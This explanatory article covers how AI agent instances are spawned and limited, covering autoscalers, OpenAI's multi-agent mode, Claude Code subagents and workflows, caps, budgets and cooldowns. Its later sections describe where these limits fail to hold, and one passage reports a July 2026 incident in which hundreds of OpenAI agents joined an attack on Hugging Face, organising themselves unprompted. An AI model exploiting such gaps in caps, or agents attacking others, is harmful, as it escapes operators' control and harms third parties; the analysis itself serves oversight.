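# Limits on how many copies of an AI agent run: spawning, caps and cooldowns

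## What an AI agent instance is and how new ones are created

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps. It calls tools such as a web search, a file editor or a command line, reads the results, and chooses the next step. One trained model can drive many agents at once, and several widely used products now let a running agent start others to share its work. Operators can cap how many agents run at once or how many a run may ever create, limit how many generations descend from the first agent, set a budget, or require a wait between starts. They usually do this to control costs and avoid overloading machines. Some also argue that such limits make AI safer, because fewer running copies can do less and are easier to watch. Whether that argument holds depends a good deal on what counts as a copy and what makes the count go up.

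One person working on one project can use hundreds of agents without starting each one himself. Jarred Sumner did this when he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, he used a series of workflows, which are scripts that start and coordinate agents. One workflow went through every field of every data structure in the old code and settled a technical question about how the Rust version should handle it in memory. The next translated the program file by file, with hundreds of agents working in parallel and two reviewers on each file. A repair loop then ran the build and the tests until both came out clean. Eleven days after the first commit, the result was roughly 750,000 lines of Rust that passed 99.8% of the existing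 tests. The quality of the code remains an open question, because Anthropic was promoting its own product and the new version was not yet in production when it wrote the article.

### Models, replicas, instances and agents

The word "copy" can refer to several things. A model is the trained weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in one or more files. To use the model, an operator starts a server process, called a replica, that loads the weights into the memory of one or more chips. An instance is one running conversation or task, with its own state and its own context (the text the model has read and written so far). An agent is an instance that uses tools in a loop. When an agent starts another agent to do part of its task, the new one is a subagent. The root agent is the first agent in a run, from which all the others descend. Spawning means starting a new agent instance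 while the system is running.

One replica serves many instances at once, so the number of replicas differs from the number of instances. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and the chips must work through the weights for each piece. Server software groups conversations so that a single pass through the weights produces the next piece of text for all of them. Each conversation needs its own memory only for its context and the intermediate results the server has computed from it. Starting another instance therefore takes a request and some spare memory, while a new replica requires hardware and time to load the weights.

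A hypothetical company might run four replicas of one model, each with room for 50 conversations. It could have no instances running at night and 200 at noon with the same four replicas, so an inspector who counted servers would miss the change. At noon, its engineers could truthfully say that one, four or 200 copies of its AI were running, depending on whether they counted models, replicas or instances.

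Counting instances is difficult because agents spend much of their time idle. An agent may be generating text, or it may be waiting for a tool, another agent or a person's permission. It may also have finished. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, most kinds of finished subagent in Claude Code can start again when the main agent sends them a message. They keep their full history of tool calls, results and reasoning, and the task list shows them as running under their old identifier. Two built-in kinds, for exploring code and for planning, run only once. Claude Code keeps the transcripts for 30 days by default. A finished subagent is therefore closer to a paused one than to a deleted one, and anyone counting copies has to decide whether to include it.

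### Instances that follow from load

The older way to create copies is with an autoscaler, a program that adds or removes workers according to measured load, without any decision by a model. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, includes a standard autoscaler. Its *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* documentation gives the full rule.

The autoscaler runs as a loop, once every 15 seconds by default. It reads a load figure for each worker, which may be processor use, memory use or some measure of the operator's choosing, such as the number of tasks in a queue. It averages the figure over all workers and compares the average with a target that the operator has set. The new number of workers follows from a single formula, in which the outer brackets stand for rounding up to a whole number:

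desired workers = ⌈ current workers × (measured load ÷ target load) ⌉

Suppose 4 workers have 30 queued tasks each and the target is 10. The ratio of load to target is 3, so the formula gives 4 × 3 = 12 workers and the autoscaler starts 8 more. If the 120 tasks then spread evenly, each worker has 10, the ratio is 1 and the next pass changes nothing. When the queue later falls to 4 tasks per worker, the formula gives 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 and the autoscaler goes down to 5 workers, though it waits longer before removing workers than before adding them.

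Because the rule uses averages, it can miss differences between individual workers. One worker with 90 tasks and three with 10 also average 30, and the autoscaler again orders 12. The autoscaler ignores small deviations. Its default tolerance is 10%, so with a target of 10 it doesn't change the number of workers when the average is between 9 and 11. If an operator specifies several measures, the autoscaler calculates a number of workers for each and uses the largest, up to an overall maximum that the operator sets. If it cannot read one of the measures, it will still add workers based on the others but will not remove any. Both choices err towards too many workers, which makes sense for a website whose visitors would otherwise wait.

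Kubernetes also dampens increases in the number of workers. When the ratio indicates that more are needed, the autoscaler counts workers with missing readings as having no load. If it is scaling on processor use, it does the same for workers that are still starting. This lowers the average load, so the autoscaler adds fewer workers. Without such a correction, it could keep adding workers for a slow-starting program, such as a server that has to read a large model into memory, while the first batch was still loading.

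What the extra workers mean for the number of agents depends on how the operator has built the system. If each worker is a replica of the model, the autoscaler only makes room. Twelve replicas can serve more conversations than four, but no new conversation begins until a request arrives. If each worker is instead a program that takes one task from the queue and runs an agent on it, then new workers are new agents, and the step from 4 to 12 triples the number of agents at work. (Kubernetes calls its workers replicas in either case, whether or not they hold a model.)

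### Instances that a model starts

In the other route, the running model calls for another agent much as it calls for a web search. OpenAI offers this in beta as a multi-agent mode of its Responses API, the interface through which developers' programs send requests to its models. Turning the mode on gives the root agent six additional actions, which OpenAI's servers carry out without involving the developer's program.

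In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer's program sends a pull request (a proposed code change) for review, with an instruction to use three agents, one each for correctness, security and missing tests, and to reconcile their findings. OpenAI's servers add a standing message that the developer cannot edit or remove. According to this message, the root agent can spawn subagents, which can spawn their own, and all of them are equally capable and have the same tools. The message also gives the maximum number of agents that can be active at once.

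The root agent then calls `spawn_agent` three times, each time passing a name, a first task and a setting for how much of the conversation so far the child receives. Each child gets an address that shows its ancestry, such as `/root/security`. The root agent has nothing to do until a report comes in, so it calls `wait_agent`, which keeps its turn open until something arrives in its mailbox. The reviewers work in parallel, each in its own context, and each sends its final answer directly to the agent that spawned it.

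Meanwhile, the root agent can direct its existing agents. For example, it can use `send_message` to tell the security reviewer that the login page is out of scope. This queues the message without starting a new turn. If two reviewers contradict each other, the root agent can use `followup_task` to send one back to the disputed line, and that agent starts or resumes work with its existing context. `interrupt_agent` stops an agent's current turn but keeps its context, and `list_agents` returns every agent in the tree with its status and latest task. At the end, the root agent merges duplicate findings, resolves contradictions and writes the review. In OpenAI's example, the developer's program keeps only this final text and discards everything the subagents wrote.

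It helps to follow the count through such a run. Suppose, going a little beyond OpenAI's example, that the security reviewer starts a child of its own to check an outside library, and that the root agent later sends the correctness reviewer back for a second look. With the root agent included, the numbers are these:

| Moment in the run | Created so far | Working | Waiting | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
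| The request arrives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The root agent has spawned three reviewers and waits | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The correctness reviewer is done; the security reviewer waits for its child | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All reports are in; the correctness reviewer takes a second look | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The root agent writes the final review | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

While the security reviewer waits for its child, two agents are working, four are unfinished and five exist. In the fourth row, work resumes without a new agent because a follow-up task wakes an existing one. A limit on agents created would therefore treat this run differently from a limit on active agents.

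The developer can do this counting because the response includes a record of every spawn. However, in OpenAI's sample output, the task a parent gives a child and the messages between agents are encrypted, so the developer can read only who sent and received them. Counting requests instead would not work, because one request can contain a whole tree of agents and one run can take several requests. When an agent needs a tool that runs on the developer's side, it pauses until the developer's program returns the result, which requires a new request over an ordinary web connection.

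Claude Code offers something similar with its ordinary subagents. A user, or Claude on the user's behalf, writes a short file for each kind of subagent with a name, a description of when to use it, instructions and, optionally, a model and a list of tools. Claude delegates a task when it fits one of the descriptions. Like OpenAI's root agent, it delegates turn by turn, and each result returns to the conversation in which Claude delegated the task.

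In the dynamic workflows that Sumner used for Bun, Claude writes a JavaScript script that a separate program runs in the background. According to Anthropic, the model decides at each turn what to start next when it uses ordinary subagents, whereas in a workflow the script contains the loops, branches and intermediate results, and only the final answer enters the model's context. The script starts subagents with three commands: `agent()` starts one, `pipeline()` runs one for each item in a list, and `parallel()` starts a set of agent tasks together and waits for all of them. For example, a script that reviews a large change might list the changed files, pass the list to `pipeline()`, and then call `agent()` once to rank and deduplicate the findings.

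Such a script need not state how many agents it will start. The number depends on the length of the list, and so on the state of the code that day. Anthropic also suggests workflows that search in rounds until a round finds nothing new, or that repair and test until a check passes or progress stops. Nobody knows beforehand how many rounds these will take. Depending on the session's settings, Claude Code shows the user the planned phases before a workflow starts and lets them read the script. When no user is present, it skips this prompt and applies the session's permission rules to the launch. Even a user who reads and approves the script may learn the number of agents only as it runs.

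Failures raise the number further. If an agent's output stops arriving for long enough, the program restarts it from the same prompt, up to five times. Each new attempt has no access to the previous transcript, so a single agent in the script can be six separate attempts. Relaunching an interrupted workflow can also add instances. Agents that completed return their saved results, but if a script started agents A, B, C and D in that order and B failed, a relaunch reuses A's result and runs B, C and D again, even if C and D had finished. Claude Code blocks scripts from reading the clock or drawing random numbers so that relaunches repeat the same `agent()` calls.

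A person can ask for a workflow in plain words or with the keyword "ultracode". The keyword works only in a prompt that a human types, not in a scheduled prompt or a pull request comment that reaches the conversation automatically. The user can also switch ultracode on for a whole session, which leaves the individual spawning decisions to Claude. Claude then plans a workflow for every task it judges substantial, and a single request can lead to several workflows in sequence, such as one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change.

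### What a child takes from its parent

A new agent needs a model, tools, permissions and initial context. At OpenAI, all agents in a tree share the model and tools of the original request, and the parent chooses only how much of the conversation to pass on. Claude Code makes much more adjustable, and much of the setup depends on whether the child is a fresh subagent or a fork, which is a subagent that starts with its parent's entire conversation.

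| | OpenAI subagent | Claude Code subagent | Claude Code fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same as the whole tree | Parent's model unless a setting or the parent names another | Same as parent |
| Tools | Same as the whole tree | Parent's tools minus some, or a shorter list from its definition | Same as parent |
| Context | As much as the parent passes on | A task message, project instructions and a snapshot of the code repository's status | Full conversation so far |

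By default, a subagent runs on the same model as the agent that spawned it. If the main conversation runs on Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, and starts a reviewer on the smaller Haiku, then whatever the reviewer spawns also runs on Haiku unless someone has specified otherwise. Fresh subagents also have fewer tools. Claude Code withholds the tool for asking the user questions, for example, and subagents that run in the background, as most do, get a reduced set of built-in tools. A definition can restrict the tools further, so that a reviewer can read files but not change them. Forks are exempt from these restrictions, but they cannot create forks of their own. When a task needs the parent's background, a fork is also cheaper than a fresh subagent because the server can reuse its earlier processing of the identical opening text.

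Claude Code has several permission modes, ranging from one that asks the user before risky steps to one that skips the prompts. A subagent can run without prompts only if the main conversation does, whatever the subagent's own definition requests. If the main conversation is in a read-only planning mode, an ordinary subagent stays in that mode too. No message from another agent counts as the user's approval, so a parent agent cannot approve its child's actions on the user's behalf. However, if a background subagent asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant applies to the whole session, including the main conversation.

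Agents in a workflow use the session's permission rules and, by default, its model, though a script can name a different model for any stage. When an automatic classifier reviews actions in place of the user, Claude Code marks the prompt that a script gives to an agent as computed text, and the classifier does not treat it as a request from the user. OpenAI's multi-agent mode has no comparable range of permission modes, but developer-defined tools run in the developer's own program, which has to execute each call and can refuse calls from any agent.

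The important difference for limits is how alike the copies are. The agents in an OpenAI tree, or in a set of Claude Code forks, use the same model and the same tools and differ only in what they have read. A Claude Code run with narrow agent definitions, however, can contain fifty agents of which only one can write to a file. Counting the agents would not distinguish that run from one in which all fifty can.

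### A fixed rule and a learned habit

Anyone with the load figures and settings can calculate how many workers an autoscaler such as Kubernetes's will run next. A model's decision to delegate follows no such formula, and the wording of the prompt can change it. OpenAI gives developers two sample instructions. One forbids spawning unless the user explicitly asks for it. The other declares proactive delegation active and calls for subagents whenever parallel work would materially improve speed or quality, leaving the model to judge what counts as a material improvement. Anthropic advises users to put "use proactively" in a subagent's description if they want Claude to call on it more often. It also supplies a command that runs realistic prompts and measures how reliably Claude delegates to a given subagent.

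Spawning subagents can also trigger autoscaling. When a root agent spawns twenty subagents, their twenty streams of requests increase the load on the servers, and an autoscaler that monitors load adds replicas to handle it. The autoscaling formula doesn't account for whether the load came from customers or from an agent's own descendants, so an operator who relies on autoscaling in effect lets the model's delegation decisions influence how much hardware is running, up to any maximum the operator has set.

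Prompts act on tendencies that models acquire in training, and the companies publish little about those tendencies. The most informative account is secondhand, from the newsletter Understanding AI. It draws on interviews with Noam Brown, who has worked on multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI and earlier built systems that play poker and the board game Diplomacy. According to Brown, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message one another, and encourages them to reach objectives together. He described this as very hard to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and incoming messages disrupted their work. Asked what had changed, he pointed mainly to models becoming more general and more powerful.

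Brown had long thought that research on cooperating agents relied on too much guidance to scale. As late as 2025, OpenAI presented multi-agent AI at its developer conference with much of the architecture prescribed and a formal hierarchy. The newer agents decide how to divide the work according to the task. Understanding AI connects this training with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face and organised themselves into teams without being told to. The connection is plausible, and Brown regretted that the public first saw these abilities in the attack. But it is still an inference from interviews, since OpenAI has not published the training method.

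Brown described skills that help existing agents cooperate, such as messaging and working towards a common objective. His reported remarks do not establish that OpenAI also rewards a readiness to start new agents, which matters most for the number of copies. It would not be surprising if training models to cooperate also made them readier to start new agents, since a model that gets good results from helpers has a reason to call for them, but this is a guess. Testing how often successive models spawn agents under the same prompt would settle the question better than interviews can.

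Ethan Mollick, who teaches management and writes from outside the AI laboratories, gives an account consistent with Brown's in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*. He withdraws his prediction that people would have to manage their agents, deciding what to delegate and designing the organisation much as one builds a company, and that this would take time to work out. He now thinks that models learn to organise work themselves, as they earlier learned to find their own information and plan their own steps. This is an experienced user's judgement, unsupported by measurements. If he and Brown are right, the number of agents that a request produces depends partly on the model, so an operator who replaces a model with its successor may find that the same prompt and settings start a different number of agents.

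## Maximum counts, depth limits and budgets

An operator who cannot predict how many agents a model will start can still set limits that apply whatever the model does. Each of the five main kinds of limit caps a different quantity, so a run can stay within one limit while another quantity grows far beyond what the operator intended.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrency cap | Agents active at the same moment | How many agents follow one another over time |
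| Cap on children per agent | Subagents that one agent may start, also called its fan-out | How many agents may have children |
| Depth limit | Generations of subagents below the root agent | How many agents each generation has |
| Total cap | Agents that one run may ever create | How many of them work at once, and how long each works |
| Token or spending budget | The text that the whole run processes, or its price | How many agents share the work |

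(Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.)

In the code review from the previous section, the root agent started three reviewers and the security reviewer started a child, which makes four subagents in two generations. No more than three were unfinished at any moment, so the run fits under a concurrency cap of three. That was partly luck, because the run would have needed a fourth slot if the security reviewer had asked for its child while the correctness reviewer was still working. Under a depth limit of one, the security reviewer would have had to check the outside library itself. A spending budget would apply in the same way to all these arrangements if they cost the same.

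A cap on children can count every child an agent ever starts, or only those currently active. If only active children count, an agent with a cap of five can start five, wait for them to finish, start five more, and repeat this indefinitely. Such a rule is a concurrency cap for a single parent, and only a lifetime count limits the size of the tree.

### Why makers set limits

Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives the clearest reasons for such limits, in this case on the script-driven runs described earlier. By default, a workflow can have up to 16 agents active at once, or fewer on a machine with few processors, to limit the use of local resources. The model runs on a provider's servers, but its agents' commands often run on the user's computer, and 16 agents building and testing programs can use all of a laptop's processing power. A workflow can also create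 at most 1,000 agents in total per run. This limit is meant to prevent runaway loops, such as a script that keeps searching because its stopping condition is never met, and it also limits how much such a script can cost.

Cost and usage limits matter for ordinary subagents too. According to Anthropic, each subagent sends its own requests, which count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation. If twenty subagents each use as much as the main conversation would, together they use in one hour what the conversation alone would use in twenty hours.

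OpenAI recommends its default of three active subagents for most workloads but doesn't explain why it chose three. It warns that more subagents can use more tokens, and it advises developers to use a single agent when several would compete over the same changing resource. Two agents editing the same file, for instance, can overwrite each other's work. Possible collisions grow faster than the number of agents, since 3 agents form 3 pairs and 20 agents form 190. A cap of two or more makes collisions rarer but can't rule them out. It is better to give each agent its own copy of the files and merge the results afterwards, as Anthropic suggests for large migrations.

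These reasons all concern machines, bills and mistakes in delegation. Neither company presents its limits as protection against agents that work against their users, which probably explains some of the exceptions described below.

### How large a tree can grow

Suppose that every agent may start at most *b* children over its lifetime and that the depth limit is *d*. The root agent can have *b* children. Each of these can have *b* children of its own, so the second generation has at most *b*² agents, the third at most *b*³, and so on. The largest possible number of subagents is therefore

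b + b² + … + b^d = b × (b^d − 1) ÷ (b − 1)

where the short form on the right holds for any *b* above 1. The bound grows quickly:

| Children per agent | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 62 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 155 | 780 | 3,905 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,110 | 11,110 | 111,110 |

Most of the subagents in a full tree are in the last generation. With five children per agent and five levels, that generation holds 3,125 of the 3,905 subagents. Removing one level lowers the maximum to 780, a cut of 80%. Keeping five levels but allowing only four children per agent lowers it to 1,364, a cut of 65%. An operator who wants a much lower maximum without changing how many children each agent may have would therefore do best to reduce the depth first.

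These bounds are worst cases. A tree reaches its bound only if every agent above the last level delegates as much as it is allowed to, and most tasks don't divide that evenly. How close a real run comes depends on how readily the model delegates, which its maker can also change. Anthropic (2026) recorded such a change in Claude Code's changelog on 7 July, when it made agents less likely to hand their entire task to another subagent.

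Limiting the total number of agents this way requires both a depth limit and a cap on children per agent. With a depth limit of three and no cap on children, the root agent could start a thousand subagents in the first generation alone. If each agent can start up to five children but there is no depth limit, the generations can grow to 5, 25, 125 and so on without end.

### Why a concurrency cap leaves the total open

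A concurrency cap works like a fixed number of slots. When an agent finishes, its slot becomes free and another agent can take it. Suppose there are 3 slots and each agent works for two minutes. One slot then handles 30 agents an hour, or 720 a day, so the three slots allow 2,160 agents a day. At no moment does an observer see more than three. In general,

agents over a period = slots × length of the period ÷ average working time of an agent

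so twenty slots with the same two-minute agents allow 14,400 a day. The formula also means that speed raises the total. If a new model does the same task in one minute, three slots allow 4,320 agents a day with no change to any setting.

Ordinary subagents return their reports to the conversation that requested them, and Anthropic warns that many detailed reports can take up a significant part of the model's context. This limits workflows much less, because a workflow's loop can keep starting agents without filling any agent's context, so it makes sense that Anthropic has kept a total cap for workflows. With 16 agents running at a time and each taking two minutes, a run would reach 1,000 agents after a little over two hours.

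A budget limits a run's total spending, so it gives an operator little idea of how many agents will run unless they know what a typical agent costs. A $50 budget pays for 200 agents at an average of 25 cents each, or 2,500 at 2 cents. The advantage of a budget is that it covers work that a count of agents misses. A finished agent that resumes, or one that runs ten times longer than expected, adds to the bill without adding to the number of agents created. The same is true of restarts in a workflow, since the tokens from a stalled attempt stay in the run's total.

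Some limits apply to a single agent. In Claude Code, a subagent's definition can set a maximum number of turns. A subagent that reaches the maximum returns its output marked as partial. Claude can then resume the subagent, so the limit doesn't necessarily end its work.

### What current products allow

OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen quite different combinations. The table gives the defaults in their current documentation.

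| | OpenAI multi-agent mode | Claude Code subagents | Claude Code workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted over | One tree, without its root | One session | One run |
| Active at once | 3; no fixed upper bound on the setting | 20; any positive whole number | 16, or fewer on small machines; from 1 to 256 |
| Children per agent | No cap | No cap | Up to 4,096 items in one parallel or pipeline call |
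| Depth | No fixed limit | 3 levels; adjustable | No separate limit given |
| Total | No fixed limit | No cap | 1,000 |

OpenAI has the lowest default for active agents and the fewest limits of other kinds. The active-agent limit covers descendants at every depth, so a deep tree gets no more slots than a flat one. A developer who raises the setting to 500 meets no further limit in the multi-agent mode itself, because OpenAI caps neither the depth of the tree nor the total number of subagents a run may create. Anyone who wants a total cap has to build it, for instance by counting the spawn records in the response and ending the run when the count passes a threshold.

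Claude Code's ordinary subagents have a depth limit and a concurrency cap, but no limit on the total. The tree formula requires a lifetime cap on children. Without one, a three-level tree can grow to any size, as long as no more than 20 subagents run at a time. Workflows have a hard limit on the total, and their concurrency setting is the only one in the table with a fixed maximum.

Workflows also have softer limits below the hard ones. Claude Code sends the model a size guideline, which by default is fewer than 10 agents, or fewer than 5 for users on the cheaper Pro plan. Users can choose a large size, with fewer than 50 agents, or no guideline. The guideline is advice, and a prompt that calls for a different scale overrides it. If a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens, Claude Code shows a warning but lets the run continue. By default, a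 workflow could therefore grow to a hundred times the suggested size before reaching the total cap. To estimate the cost in advance, users can first run the workflow on a small part of the job, such as one directory of a large project.

### How Claude Code's limits changed in 2026

Claude Code's subagents could not start subagents of their own until 10 June 2026, when Anthropic released *v2.1.172*, which allowed five levels of nesting. In its notes for that week, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the limit was meant "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". A depth limit alone is poorly suited to that purpose, because it stops long chains but does not restrict how many subagents each agent starts. At that time, Claude Code also had no general cap on how many subagents ran at once.

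Over the next two months, Anthropic changed the defaults four more times:

| Date | Levels of subagents | Active at once | Total per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 5 | No cap | No cap |
| 17 July | 5 | No cap | 200 |
| 21 July | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| 24 July | 3 | 20 | 200 |
| 7 August | 3 | 20 | No cap |

According to Anthropic, the July cap of 200 in total was meant to stop runaway delegation loops, and it came with a similar limit of 200 web searches per session. The July cap of 20 was meant to keep one message from starting an unbounded number of background agents. The release with that cap also switched nesting off by default. Ishikawa, of the Japanese cloud company Classmethod, listed the new default as a breaking change in *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), because anyone who relied on several levels of subagents now had to set the depth by hand.

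Nesting stayed off for only three days. Anthropic then restored it with a limit of three levels, but the changelog doesn't say why. One plausible explanation is that the new cap of 20 concurrent subagents keeps a tree of any shape from overloading the machine, which the depth limit did poorly. If so, the three-level limit mainly guards against chains in which agents keep passing work down.

Anthropic removed the total cap so that long-running sessions would no longer refuse new subagents (*Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026*, 2026). With all 20 slots in use and two-minute agents, a session could reach 200 in twenty minutes, which might well be a runaway loop. A session that started one subagent an hour would reach the same total after a little more than eight days without being a runaway. The cap treated the two alike because the count never fell unless a user reset it with the `/clear` command,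 and an unattended session may have nobody there to type it. Workflows avoid most of this problem because each run has its own count and is expected to end.

The removal means that, since 7 August, a delegation loop slow enough to stay within 20 active subagents can continue until the user notices it or the money runs out.

### How a program enforces a limit

When a model requests a new agent, the surrounding program compares the current count with the limit, then either starts the agent or returns an error. This admission check runs outside the model, so it works even if the model has ignored or misread its instructions. The size guideline for workflows has no such check and takes effect only through what the model writes.

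Simultaneous spawns can push the number of subagents past the cap. Suppose the cap is 20 and 19 subagents are running when two agents each request a child at the same time. If the program handles the requests in parallel, it can read a count of 19 for both and start both children, bringing the total to 21. To prevent this, the program must check and increase the count in a single atomic step, meaning one that no other request can interrupt. The first request then takes the last slot, and the second fails. If agents start from several machines, those machines must all use the same counter.

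The same fault can appear in limits that users write themselves. Claude Code lets users run their own script before a tool call, and the script can block the call. An operator who wants the old total cap back could write a script that counts spawns in a file and blocks the 201st. But if two agents spawn others at the same time, two copies of the script may both read 199 before either writes 200, and one spawn goes uncounted.

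The program also has to free a slot when an agent ends, including when it crashes. If it doesn't, the count rises until the program refuses every request, even when no agents are running. If it frees the slot while the old agent is still shutting down, old and new agents overlap. To prevent this, when a user stops a workflow and asks for it again, Claude Code refuses the relaunch until the stopped run's agents have exited.

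A depth limit is simpler to enforce. An agent's level is fixed when it starts, so the program needs no shared counter. Claude Code therefore withholds the spawning tool from subagents at the last level, which prevents spawning attempts that would fail. According to Anthropic, such a subagent does the delegated work itself and returns one summary. Withholding the tool would work badly for a concurrency cap, because the number of active agents can change from one step to the next.

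Forks are an exception. A fork at the last level keeps the spawning tool in its list, but the tool returns an error. The likely reason is cost, since the server can reuse the opening text for a fork, and that text includes the list of tools.

An admission check can also depend on the kind of agent being started. Claude Code has a mode in which a classifier approves actions in place of the user, and since June that classifier has also reviewed each subagent before launch. Anthropic added this step because a subagent could previously request a blocked action without review. Permission rules can block subagents by name or model, so an operator could forbid those that run on the expensive Opus and allow others. Blocking the spawning tool prevents all subagents from starting, which is equivalent to a cap of zero.

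### Refusing or queueing

When no slot is free, the program can refuse the request or queue it. Claude Code refuses to spawn another ordinary subagent when 20 are running. It returns the error "Concurrent subagent limit reached", which includes an instruction not to retry. Without that instruction, a model might repeat the call many times, using tokens on each attempt. Spawning works again as soon as the number running falls below the limit.

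Queueing requests for new agents when all slots are full, instead of refusing them, can cause a deadlock. Suppose 20 reviewers fill all the slots and each asks for a child agent to verify its findings. By default, a Claude Code subagent that starts another waits for that agent's report. If the waiting reviewers kept their slots and the program queued their requests, no reviewer could finish without its child, and no child could start until a reviewer finished. Refusing the requests avoids the deadlock because each reviewer can then check its own findings or report them unchecked.

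A workflow can queue safely because the script that starts the agents is not an agent and takes up no slot. The script can pass a list of up to 4,096 items to a single command. By default, only 16 agents run at once, and the remaining items wait. Claude Code rejects a longer list with an error because, Anthropic explains, a silent cap would drop part of the work without notifying the script. Even a permitted list can exceed the limit of 1,000 agents per run, as 4,096 items with one agent each would.

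Claude Code can also pause a workflow run when an agent reaches the usage limit of the user's subscription. The agents that hit the limit wait for it to reset, no new ones start, and the run then resumes automatically. This happens only in interactive sessions, and only if the limit resets within 24 hours. A run can wait twice. If it reaches the limit a third time, the affected agent fails.

Only a budget directly limits how much work agents do. If a cap prevents a parent agent from delegating, the parent may do everything itself in one long run, so a tighter cap can leave the amount of work almost unchanged while fewer agents do it more slowly.

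### Where the limits do not hold

Claude Code's cap of 20 applies when Claude uses the spawning tool to request a new subagent. Anthropic lists several ways the number of running agents can exceed the cap. For example, a fork that a user starts by hand takes a slot, but the cap never blocks it. This is sensible, because a person's explicit request should probably not fail because the model has filled the slots.

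Resumed agents are a more serious exception. When Claude sends a message to a finished subagent, the subagent takes a new slot, but the program does not check the limit. Suppose 20 subagents finish and Claude starts 20 more. If Claude then sends questions to the first 20, 40 are running under a cap of 20. This happens because the program checks the limit only when it creates an agent, although the load on the machine comes from all the agents at work. OpenAI defines its cap as a limit on active subagent turns, so by that wording a resumed agent counts toward the cap.

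Workflow agents and members of an agent team (a group of Claude Code sessions under a lead agent) have separate counts and limits from ordinary subagents. A session can therefore run 20 ordinary subagents and a workflow of 16 agents at once, for a total of 36 besides the main conversation, without exceeding either limit. The cap on ordinary subagents applies per session, so a developer with five sessions open on the same computer can have 100 running.

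Ultracode is a setting that makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task. While it is on, Claude Code does not enforce the cap of 20 for ordinary subagents and hides the warning about large workflows. Anthropic says that a user who turns it on has already opted in to large runs. The limit of 1,000 total agents still applies, but to each workflow separately. An organisation cannot switch off ultracode alone, so if it wants the cap of 20 to apply everywhere, it has to turn off workflows entirely, which also disables ultracode.

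These exceptions are tolerable in a limit that protects a laptop, because running 24 agents instead of 20 slows the machine down for a while. Anyone relying on the limit of 20 for safety would have to account for the exceptions, because uncounted agents can do the same things as counted ones.

Claude Code's `--max-budget-usd` option, which ends a run when its estimated cost reaches a set amount, did not stop background subagents until the release of 21 July. Such subagents were not rare by then, because Anthropic had made subagents run in the background by default on 1 July. According to the release notes, as reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*, Claude Code now denies new spawns and halts running background agents once the run reaches the cap. Both measures are necessary, because up to 20 existing agents could go on spending if they were not halted, and their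 parent could start replacements if new spawns were still allowed.

Even a budget that stops everything can overshoot slightly, because a program may be able to calculate a request's cost only after the model has answered. If 20 agents are each partway through a 10-cent request, the final bill could be $2 above the limit. The program also needs the correct prices. On 21 August, Anthropic corrected the cost estimates that Claude Code's spending limit uses for customers who pay 10% more to have the model run only in the United States. Until then, one of these customers who set a $100 limit could have spent about $110 before Claude Code stopped the run.

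## Cooldowns and limits on the rate of spawning

A cap doesn't limit how quickly the number of agents reaches it. Under a cap of 1,000, a run can grow from one agent to 1,000 within seconds or over a week. A cooldown limits that speed by requiring a wait between one spawning or scaling action and the next. Cooldowns are standard in autoscaling, where they allow for the time new workers need to start.

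### Why autoscalers wait

An autoscaler can keep adding workers while the first batch is still starting. Huawei Cloud's *What Is a Cooldown Period and Why Is It Required?* explains that this happens because the alarms that triggered the addition of a new server can keep firing until that server begins to take requests.

Suppose four workers share a comfortable load of 40 tasks a minute, or ten each. At minute 0 the load rises to 60 tasks a minute and stays there, so the right number of workers is now six. The autoscaler checks the load once a minute, adding two workers if each has more than 12 tasks a minute and removing two if each has fewer than 8. A new worker takes three minutes to start, and a worker due for removal keeps taking its share of tasks for three minutes before it stops.

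| Minute | Working, no cooldown | Action | Working, five-minute cooldown | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Add 2 | 4 | Add 2 |
| 1 | 4 | Add 2 | 4 | Wait |
| 2 | 4 | Add 2 | 4 | Wait |
| 3 | 6 | None | 6 | Wait |
| 4 | 8 | Remove 2 | 6 | Wait |
| 5 | 10 | Remove 2 | 6 | None |
| 6 | 10 | Remove 2 | 6 | None |
| 7 | 8 | Remove 2 | 6 | None |
| 8 | 6 | None | 6 | None |
| 9 | 4 | Add 2 | 6 | None |
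| 10 | 2 | Add 2 | 6 | None |
| 11 | 2 | Add 2 | 6 | None |
| 12 | 4 | Add 2 | 6 | None |
| 13 | 6 | None | 6 | None |

Without a cooldown, the autoscaler makes the same correction three times before the first two new workers are ready, and the number of workers overshoots to 10. It then removes too many. At minute 10, only two workers remain, with 30 tasks each, twice the load per worker that triggered the first increase. From minute 13 the cycle repeats every ten minutes, although the total load has not changed since minute 0. In Kubernetes, such swings are called flapping or thrashing.

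With a five-minute cooldown, the autoscaler measures again only after the first two workers have started, and it finds nothing to correct. The cooldown must be at least as long as the delay it covers. A two-minute cooldown would still leave the number of workers swinging between 4 and 8.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers this kind of cooldown in EC2 Auto Scaling, a service that adds and removes rented servers. According to AWS's *Scaling cooldowns for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*, the default is 300 seconds, counted from when the last new server finishes launching. In the example, the next action could therefore come no earlier than minute 8. The cooldown applies only to what AWS calls simple scaling policies, which add or remove servers when an alarm fires. It doesn't delay the replacement of a broken server or an increase the operator has scheduled.

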